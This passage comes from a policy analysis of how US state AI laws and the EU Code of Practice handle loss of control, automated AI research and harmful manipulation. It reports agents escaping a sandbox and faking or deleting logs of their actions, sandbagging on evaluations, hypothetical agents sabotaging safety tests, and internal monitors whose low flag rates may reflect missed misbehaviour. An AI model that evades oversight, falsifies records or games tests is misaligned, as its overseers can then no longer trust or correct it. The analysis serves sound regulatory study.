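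Evidence for the first condition comes from METR, which found that agents extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked passages, all of them small in scale. The scorer was part of OpenAI's test, and the records were one of the company's ways of seeing what its agents had done, so it would be a weak reply for OpenAI to say that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and not the company.

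The condition about evaluations is less of an obstacle than some reporting suggests. The law excludes evaluations only in the deception category, and only when the developer designed them to bring out deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation, ExploitGym, measures hacking.

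The remaining condition, about increased risk, is the hardest to settle. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and acknowledged that its models can exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient. The faking was minor, though, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A developer could reasonably have reported the breach under this category, but the wording doesn't clearly require it.

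The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, decided that OpenAI did not have to file one. Jonathan Snow of that office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their evidence that agents had tampered with records. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", a statement that does not address the deception category.

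Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, which did not trigger SB 53 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November 2026 under older laws, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state is seeking a court order and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. Bonta said the incident "was entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

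According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. If the figures are right, the reporting duty reveals little about near-disasters, since a developer can lose control of its agents dozens of times without anyone being hurt.

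The Code's reporting rules fit the breach much better. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. This duty applies throughout a model's life, including development. If OpenAI has taken on the safety chapter, as seems likely, and the breach was "serious", its report was due by 25 July. Confidentiality rules protect these reports, so outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI sent one. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, but that is not a finding that this breach was reportable.

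### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A developer can learn a great deal about weapons risks by testing what its model can contribute, because the person who wants to build the weapon supplies the intention. Loss of control may involve no such person, so the model has to be able to escape control and also tend to do so without being asked. The Code names eight possible causes of loss of control, and its separate list of risk sources classifies some of them as capabilities and others as propensities, or tendencies.

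| Cause named in the Code | In plain terms | Ability or tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | The model pursues something other than what people want | Tendency |
| Self-reasoning | It can reason about itself, including whether someone is testing it | Ability |
| Self-replication | It can copy itself | Ability |
| Self-improvement | It can make itself more capable | Ability |
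| Deception | It systematically creates false beliefs in others | Both |
| Resistance to goal modification | It resists attempts to change its aims | Tendency |
| Power-seeking behaviour | It gathers more access or resources than its task needs | Tendency |
| Creating or improving AI autonomously | It can build or improve AI models without people | Ability |

The invented company could test both whether its model can escape and whether it tends to escape without being told to. In the first test, the company seals the model in a test computer and tells it to get out, and the model succeeds in 12 of 30 attempts. In the second, it gives the model an impossible bookkeeping task without mentioning escape, and the model gets out in 1 of every 400 runs. The American statutes tie thresholds to capabilities, so they concern only the first result. Under the Code, the tier must include the capability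 and may also include the tendency.

Adding a tendency to a tier's criteria can weaken the tier. If the company's tier required both ten successful escapes and frequent unprompted ones, a very capable model that behaved well in tests would stay below it. If either result were enough, the tier would be stricter than one based on ability alone. The Code permits both versions if the company can justify its choice.

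One view is that capability tests are enough. If a model cannot escape even when testers instruct it to and give it all the help they can, it is very unlikely to escape on its own. Capability therefore sets an upper limit on the risk, and the developer does not have to guess whether the model would try to escape.

Tendencies are also hard to measure because they vary with the setup. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. A 100-fold drop would take the invented company's model from 1 in 400 to 1 in 40,000. A developer could choose the setup that gave the lower rate.

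The opposing view is that an ability threshold stops being informative once all new leading models cross it, because it cannot show which of them needs the most care. The model that drove most of the breach was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model in the same tests, which played a smaller part. Similar scale does not prove equal ability, but it suggests that something besides ability made a difference.

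OpenAI's review of the main model's training supports the same conclusion. As training went on, agents probed the limits of their test environments more often, and severe cases of unauthorised communication increased. A rising hacking score would have shown that the model was getting better at hacking, but not whether it was becoming more likely to hack without permission.

The circumstances of the breach suggest that a test of tendencies should include impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. A developer could count how often its agents respond to impossible tasks by giving up, asking for help or looking for a way out.

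Running more agents also increases the risk. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. At the invented company's rate of 1 escape in 400 runs, 20,000 runs would produce about 50 escapes. METR also found that the agents helped one another reach milestones that none could have reached alone, so a test that scores each agent separately can underestimate what a group can do.

Models can distort tests of both their capabilities and their behaviour. The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, which would make its capability score too low. A model that recognises a test could also behave better than usual.

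Capability tests are a sound way to rule out loss-of-control risk for weak models, provided the models perform as well as they can on the tests. The breach is strong evidence that some models are now too capable for these tests to rule out the risk. For those models, a developer also needs to know how often the model exceeds its limits without being asked to, under conditions at least as difficult as those in which it will be used. Neither the American statutes nor the Code expressly requires a threshold based on that measurement.

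## Automated AI research and development

Automated AI research and development is the use of AI models to build and improve AI models. AI companies run thousands of agents for ordinary research work, such as writing code, running experiments and preparing the next model's training. None of the four instruments lists automated AI research and development as a risk domain, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for it in their own frameworks.

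### Where it appears in the Code

Samwald and colleagues treat the ability to automate AI research and development as a source of risk that does not need its own tier. The same idea appears in the definition of loss of control, which may emerge from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems".

The word "autonomously" can be read to exclude AI research that people still direct. Suppose models write nearly all of a company's training code and the company now makes in one year the progress that used to take two, but its researchers still choose every experiment. The company could argue that no model is improving AI autonomously, so this cause of loss of control is absent. That would give it a reason to base its loss-of-control tier on something else.

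The Code sets stricter requirements for what a signatory tells the AI Office. Under Measure 7.1, a Model Report must describe the model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Under Measure 7.3, the signatory must outline how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ in their capabilities and tendencies. If the invented company's hacking model also writes most of the code for its successor, the report must mention it. Under Measure 7.5, the report must also cover material changes in the risk landscape, such as a new model design that makes training much more efficient, whether a person or a model came up with it.

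A company must provide a Model Report only when it puts a model on the market, so it could keep its best research model in-house for nine months without reporting on it. The six-month outlook partly closes this gap, because if the company plans to use the in-house model to improve one it already sells, the report on the public model should cover that plan. The AI Office would see the plan, but the public might not, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

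Signatories must also reassess their frameworks when they have reason to think the frameworks are no longer adequate. Measure 1.3 gives the example of a signatory materially changing how it develops models in a way that could foreseeably make a risk unacceptable. Handing most research over to agents could be such a change. Every reassessment must consider how the signatory expects to develop models over the next 12 months.

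### What the state laws cover

The California, New York and Illinois laws do not name automated AI research. They cover it only through their provisions on internal use and on models evading control.

A research agent that secretly weakens the safety tests for the next model so that the model will pass has circumvented its developer's oversight. A framework has to address that danger if the harm could exceed the floor. But if the agent does exactly what its developer asks, and the developer builds its next model in half the usual time, the speed-up is not a catastrophic risk, because no model has evaded anyone's control and nobody has been hurt.

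The definition of catastrophic risk could arguably be read somewhat more broadly. In the copy of California's law that AGORA publishes, a catastrophic risk arises when the use of "a frontier model" materially contributes to serious harm from an incident involving "a frontier model". The law doesn't expressly require these to be the same model. If a company uses one model to design a second, and the second helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, the company's use of the first arguably contributed to the deaths. A developer would reply that the legislature plainly had one model in mind. Even if the broader reading prevailed, the framework would have to address the risk from the weapon. No reading of the statutes requires a developer to measure how much its models are speeding up its research.

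### The thresholds that developers have set

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold that can be met in two ways, according to the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 12 November 2026). The first requires a single model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of improvement across models, which the policy defines as two years of progress at the baseline pace happening in one year.

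The doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, so a company that doubled its pace by hiring more people or buying more computers would not meet the threshold. The trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues. The policy distinguishes a doubling of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity. If programmers write code twice as fast but wait just as long for their experiments to finish, the models will improve at less than twice the old speed.

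The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels. A model reached the "High" level if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" level required fully automated AI research. Evidence of this could be either an agent better than human research scientists or several months in which new generations of models took a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

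The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels. A model reached one if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reached the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

A company whose progress had doubled because of AI could meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's upper level. Under Google DeepMind's wording, someone would have to decide whether a doubling is "substantial". The companies also chose different baselines, and a slow baseline year makes any later speed-up look larger.

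### Anthropic's determination

For most of 2026, Anthropic's published position was that its pace of progress had not doubled. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two and attributed the 2025 speed-up mainly to causes other than AI. METR, which had access to a private version of the report, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner.

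The estimate therefore differed from the threshold by 1.5%, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed what METR calls an "early warning threshold". Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

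Anthropic changed its position in its IPO filings. In its prospectus of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

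The day before, Anthropic had said in the technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the later statement, which concerns the company's future research rather than a single model.

Relying on expectations lets a company recognize an acceleration sooner. Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof of a doubling may already have been working at the faster pace for months. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

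Prospective investors in Anthropic learned of the determination from the filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The state laws did not require one, since California's legislature had dropped a proposed requirement to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed certain thresholds. Anthropic had promised a fuller report. In a 5 November statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

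Once the threshold is reached, the policy calls for Anthropic to record critical development activity and to use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by its staff and models. The company also plans deeper tests of whether its models pursue the aims it intends. The policy includes more demanding steps only as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to taking these steps on its own. None of the company's plans that Zinner describes includes a promise to slow its research.

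### Measuring how much research AI does

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, gives figures on the share of work that the company's models do. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, a model does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

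Claude had reached AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, for 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

Anthropic measured itself, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast models improve. If Claude began doing a quarter of the tasks but did them no faster than people had, the index would rise while the pace of improvement stayed the same.

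The figures on oversight may matter more for loss of control. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions in August. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. These low numbers could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitors miss much of their misbehavior, and the figures alone don't show which.

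In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This resembles the "High" level in OpenAI's 2025 framework, except that "High" is defined by a system's effect on every researcher in the company rather than by the tasks it can do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI also claims "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

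### METR's outside assessment

METR's assessment is the closest thing to an independent check on any of these claims, although it too relied on Anthropic's data. METR studied internal records and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

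On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because METR counted unreleased models, which regulators and the public would not normally know about.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it. That estimate is very uncertain. The baseline is also very uncertain, because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can grade, and models may have improved less at the messier work that makes up much of research.

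In informal polls, employees reported a far larger effect, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and the gap between 12 and 2 supports its caution. Someone who finishes one part of a job 12 times faster still has to wait for the other parts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026.

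Researchers reading the same evidence still disagreed. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Outsiders cannot judge who was right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. It takes no payment from AI companies, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the companies give it free access to their models.

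The evidence is good enough to conclude that AI is meaningfully speeding up research at one leading developer, but not that the pace has doubled. We can infer little from it about OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Whether the law should require a threshold

The main argument for a mandatory domain is that faster research makes every other danger arrive sooner. The invented company's model breaks into twenty-three practice networks, and the next tier is thirty. If the model's score rises by seven a year, the company has a year to prepare stronger safeguards. If that rate doubles, the company has six months. The Code usually requires Model Report updates at least every six months, so the company could reach the tier before the AI Office received another report.

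The company could detect the change by running its hacking tests more often, but it will do so only if it knows that its pace of research has changed. With a threshold for research speed, it would know when to run them more often.

Another reason is timing, since most of the American disclosure duties begin when a developer deploys a model, while the gains from automated research come earlier. A company might use a powerful model internally for months to build an even more powerful one. Anthropic acknowledges the danger in its prospectus, warning that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work, and that people may find those processes hard to understand and control.

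One objection to including automated AI research is that faster research is not itself a harm, while every other domain on the legal lists names something bad that could happen to people. Faster AI progress might bring forward better medicines and better defences against hacking as well as new weapons. The objection is convincing against adding a fourth prong to the state laws, because any incident that exceeded the harm floor would nearly always involve a later model doing something the existing prongs already cover.

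Measurement is a harder problem for the supporters. Even with 11 weeks and what it called unprecedented access, METR could not determine whether the true speedup factor was closer to 1.3 or 3. A legal threshold of two would encourage companies to choose a baseline that kept them just below it. Public benchmarks are no substitute because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

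A threshold based on full automation would be easier to apply but would take effect too late. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Anthropic's later decision supports this criticism. In November, the company judged from the progress it expected that it had met its threshold, although none of the work it measured in August was fully autonomous.

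It is also unclear what a developer should do when a model crosses such a threshold. For hacking or biology, the developer can train the model to refuse requests or restrict access to vetted customers. These measures don't suit automated AI research, because the developer itself is the customer and wants the work done. It can still monitor the work more closely, require more human approval and slow the research. If the Code made this a specified systemic risk, a signatory that judged the risk unacceptable would have to stop development until it had reduced the risk. Under the state laws, a developer would only have to describe its approach and follow it.

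A public threshold might produce documents as hard to check as METR's report, because developers could redact them. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give others "a roadmap" to go faster. California's law already lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

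These objections are much weaker against a duty to measure the pace of research and report it confidentially. A regulator could learn something useful from even an imprecise factor if it rose from 1.2 to 1.9 in a year. Confidential reporting would also avoid revealing methods to rivals.

### Proposals so far

The first draft of the EU Code of Practice, from November 2024, listed the automated use of models for AI research and development as a systemic risk, alongside loss of control. The final Code kept it only as a source of risk and a possible cause of loss of control. New York also dropped a requirement in its 2025 bill to test whether a model could help someone create another dangerous model.

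Some later proposals focus on collecting and publishing more information. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that access to this evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. It recommends collecting indicators more systematically and adopting carefully designed transparency measures. Anthropic has suggested that other developers regularly publish measurements comparable to its own. In June 2026 it also called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development, which would go much further than a reporting duty. Neither CSET's recommendation nor Anthropic's would by itself add automated research to a legal list of risks.

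Regulators could take smaller steps without new legislation. The EU's AI Office could issue guidance that an appropriate tier for loss of control should account for a model's ability to do AI research. New York's office could try to ask for measurements like Anthropic's under its power over additional reporting, though the limits of that power are unsettled.

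## Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the only one of the Code's four specified risks with no counterpart in the American statutes. Signatories must set a measurable tier for it, as they must for the other three, although researchers disagree about whether this is possible.

Samwald and colleagues define the risk as a model making possible the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or how they behave. The means are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, and the targets are either large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

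### What the definition requires

The Code does not define "distortion", the hardest word in the definition to apply. Persuasion is one of the listed means, so the risk can arise without any lies. But if every change of mind counted as distortion, the category would cover every charity and advertiser that uses a model. "Distortion" must therefore exclude some persuasion, and signatories have to decide how much.

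"Strategic" suggests that someone is pursuing a goal. The target can be either large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so a model that misleads only the nine members of a central bank's rate-setting committee could qualify. The Code doesn't say who counts as a high-stakes decision-maker. A minister or a judge on a country's highest court would clearly count. A surgeon also makes life-and-death decisions, but for one patient at a time, so misleading a surgeon is hard to describe as a risk that spreads at scale.

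The definition emphasizes long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, but it introduces both with "particularly", so neither is required. A chatbot that openly identifies itself as an AI can still manipulate people under this definition.

The definition also applies regardless of who does the distorting. If the invented company secretly trained its chatbot to favour politicians who oppose AI regulation, it would be using the model to distort the beliefs of a large population, even though no outsider was misusing it. A signatory should therefore treat its own conduct as part of the risk.

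### Ordinary persuasion, fraud and false content

Suppose a health charity has a model talk to 300,000 voters about a tobacco tax. The model says it is an AI and gives accurate figures for hospital costs. This is persuasion of a large population, but it does not seem to distort anything. If the model instead works out what frightens each voter and invents a figure to play on that fear, the case clearly falls within the definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model that uses only true facts but leaves out every argument against the tax.

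Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) distinguishes harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices, from using facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest. The distinction depends on both method and result, and a one-sided tobacco campaign fits neither description well.

Fraud overlaps with harmful manipulation when it affects enough people. If a model poses as a bank and talks 40,000 pensioners into moving their savings, it has used deception to distort the beliefs and behaviour of a large population. The Code mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights as possible effects, but does not confine the risk to politics. A signatory could argue that "strategic" implies an aim beyond money, though there is little support for this in the text. A fraud against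 one company's accounts clerk is outside the definition because it targets one person rather than a large population, and in most companies the clerk is not a high-stakes decision-maker.

False content differs from manipulation because it need not have a purpose. If a model invents a medical study while answering a question and websites repeat it to five million readers, many people will hold a false belief that nobody set out to give them. The Code includes false content among the examples that signatories must consider in their open search for other risks, and it lists a tendency to produce misinformation as a source of risk. A signatory might therefore have to address the invented study, but not under its manipulation tier.

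### What the American definition covers nearby

California's list of crimes includes extortion and theft by false pretense, so the American definition covers some conduct close to manipulation. If a model carried out the bank fraud with no meaningful human oversight, its conduct would count as theft under the definition, because it would be theft for a human. Likewise, an unsupervised model that threatened thousands of people with fake intimate images unless they paid would be committing extortion. Both cases would also have to exceed the harm floor to meet the definition. Under the Code, it makes no difference whether a human is in charge.

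Election manipulation meets no part of the American test. Suppose a party uses a model to tell two million voters that their polling stations have moved, and the false messages change the result. The prong on crimes without human oversight does not apply, because the party is directing the model. It would not apply even if the model acted alone, because deceiving voters is not murder, assault, extortion, theft or, on any ordinary meaning, a cyberattack. The model has not evaded its user's control either. Even if the case satisfied a prong, it would not reach the harm floor, because a lost election is not a death, an injury or damage to property.

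The control prong gives American developers one reason to test persuasion, because a model that persuades an engineer to give it internet access has evaded its developer's control just as much as one that escapes by hacking. This is a reason to test whether a model can persuade the developer's own staff and users, but not whether it can persuade voters.

### OpenAI removes persuasion and Google adds manipulation

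The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a beta, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, tracks three categories and omits persuasion. OpenAI also created a list of "research categories" for dangers that might later qualify for tracking, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests, but did not include persuasion there either.

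OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures govern what customers may do with a model and do not require OpenAI to find out how persuasive a new model is.

Outside commentators disagreed about the decision. Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and an anonymous safety researcher who thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted some of the other changes but not this one, arguing that covering persuasion had been a strength of the first version that other developers' frameworks lacked.

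The April 2025 version was apparently still in use in July 2026, when ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026), an entry in a tracker of company policies, listed it. If OpenAI has committed to the Code's safety chapter, it needs a manipulation tier somewhere. It could put the tier in a separate document for the AI Office, in which case the public might see only a summary or nothing.

On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI's decision, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls a "critical capability level". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that a representative told reporters the company had developed new tests with human participants.

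Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, keeps the threshold but labels it "exploratory" and says it may change substantially. As of July 2026, this was the latest version Google DeepMind listed. A model reaches the threshold if, by interacting with people, it can cause large and systematic changes in their beliefs and behavior in "identified high stakes contexts". The changes must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

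Google's threshold is narrower than the Code. If a government had a model write 800,000 forum posts in the names of invented citizens, the Code would cover the posts as deception of a large population, but Google's threshold arguably would not, because the readers never interact with the model. Google also requires a change in both beliefs and behaviour, while a change in either is enough under the Code.

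Google recommends the same level of security for a model that reaches its harmful manipulation threshold as for one that reaches its weapons or hacking thresholds. It decided against stricter security because manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. But people can only defend themselves against a campaign they notice, and the Code singles out influence they cannot detect.

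### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive current models are. Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. Three measured changes in opinion. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

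The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to world champion debaters. The debaters chose the ten policy proposals, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders also included professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information.

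| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap only slightly, and the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

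The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted models also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

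Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. This finding is the most relevant to the Code because it suggests that a model could distort the beliefs of a large population without people noticing.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

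Most of the effect on opinion faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 from the first three experiments answered, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

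These are also favourable conditions for persuasion. The participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes talking to a stranger, and few voters would give a political chatbot that much attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. They also disabled copying and pasting, which kept people from passing off AI-written text as their own but also from using prepared answers. The experiments do not show how a model would compare with a trusted friend or with someone speaking face to face.

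### Whether a tier can be measurable

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates the difficulty. The August version lists safeguards for harmful manipulation but leaves the space for the tier blank. It has tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the cyber offence tier, for example, if it solves, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours.

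The anonymous researcher in Fortune's report gave two reasons to doubt that anyone could fill it: manipulation is hard to test for before a model's release, and it is vaguer than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A working nerve agent is dangerous no matter who judges it, but people who agree on every fact about a political conversation may still disagree about whether it was manipulative.

Google DeepMind has made the most direct attempt to answer this, in nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. It randomly assigned participants to a model instructed to manipulate, a model without those instructions or a comparison condition with no AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports the results, which cover public policy, finance and health. Participants reported their beliefs and also made decisions with real stakes, so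 the researchers could see whether changes in belief led to changes in behaviour.

The studies measured how often a model changed people's minds or choices, and counted the manipulative tactics it used in transcripts. The models used these tactics most when told to, and were least effective at harmful manipulation on health topics. King reports that success in one subject did not predict success in another, so a company that tested its model only on investment decisions would learn little about how well it could manipulate people on elections. King also cautions that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

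Testing for the most serious cases also raises an ethical problem, because researchers cannot have a model try to ruin someone's health or destroy their deepest beliefs to see whether it can. Google DeepMind is still working out how to study such cases. But developers already accept substitutes for direct tests in other domains. For example, they test a model's help with biological weapons without having volunteers build one.

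Together, the two sets of experiments show that a developer can measure persuasive ability. The invented company could set its tier at a lead of five points over trained human persuaders. That is as measurable as twenty break-ins, but it would leave the company a lot of freedom in choosing the test conditions. Based on the results above, current models would be over the tier if the company hired canvassers and under it if it hired debaters. If the models were limited to messages of human length and speed, they would be far below it.

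Persuasive ability also differs somewhat from the distortion the Code describes. A test that counts emotional tricks could miss a model that overwhelms people with confident claims, many of them false. A test that measures only changes in opinion would not distinguish an honest model from a dishonest one. The company would do better to instruct its model to argue for something false and measure how many people come to believe it. This would separate distortion from ordinary persuasion, at least on questions of fact, though it would not settle the case of the one-sided tobacco campaign.

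The objection is stronger on severity. No experiment shows how large a shift on an agreement scale would endanger an election, and the answer depends heavily on how many people talk to the model and for how long. A count of computer break-ins also doesn't show how many hospitals would close, but it is much easier to trace how a break-in could close a hospital than how a conversation could change an election. A manipulation tier can therefore satisfy the Code's requirement and still be a poorer guide to danger than a hacking tier.

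A signatory also needs at least one tier that its model has not reached, so "more persuasive than expert humans" may no longer be enough on its own. A higher tier could require a lasting effect, such as a shift of at least five points that persists after three months. Few companies would delay a release that long, but the invented company could run the three-month test on its previous model, use the result to estimate how much of the new model's effect will last, and check the estimate after release.

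## Risks that the lists leave to developers

Harmful manipulation is on the European list but not the American one. Many other harms that people associate with AI, including discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to mental health, are on neither. Under the three state laws, a developer doesn't have to search for risks outside the definition of catastrophic risk or set thresholds for them. A signatory to the Code must search for such risks, but it decides for itself which ones count as systemic.

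### Harms outside the American definition

Because of the way the legislatures built the definition, it misses some kinds of harm however large they become.

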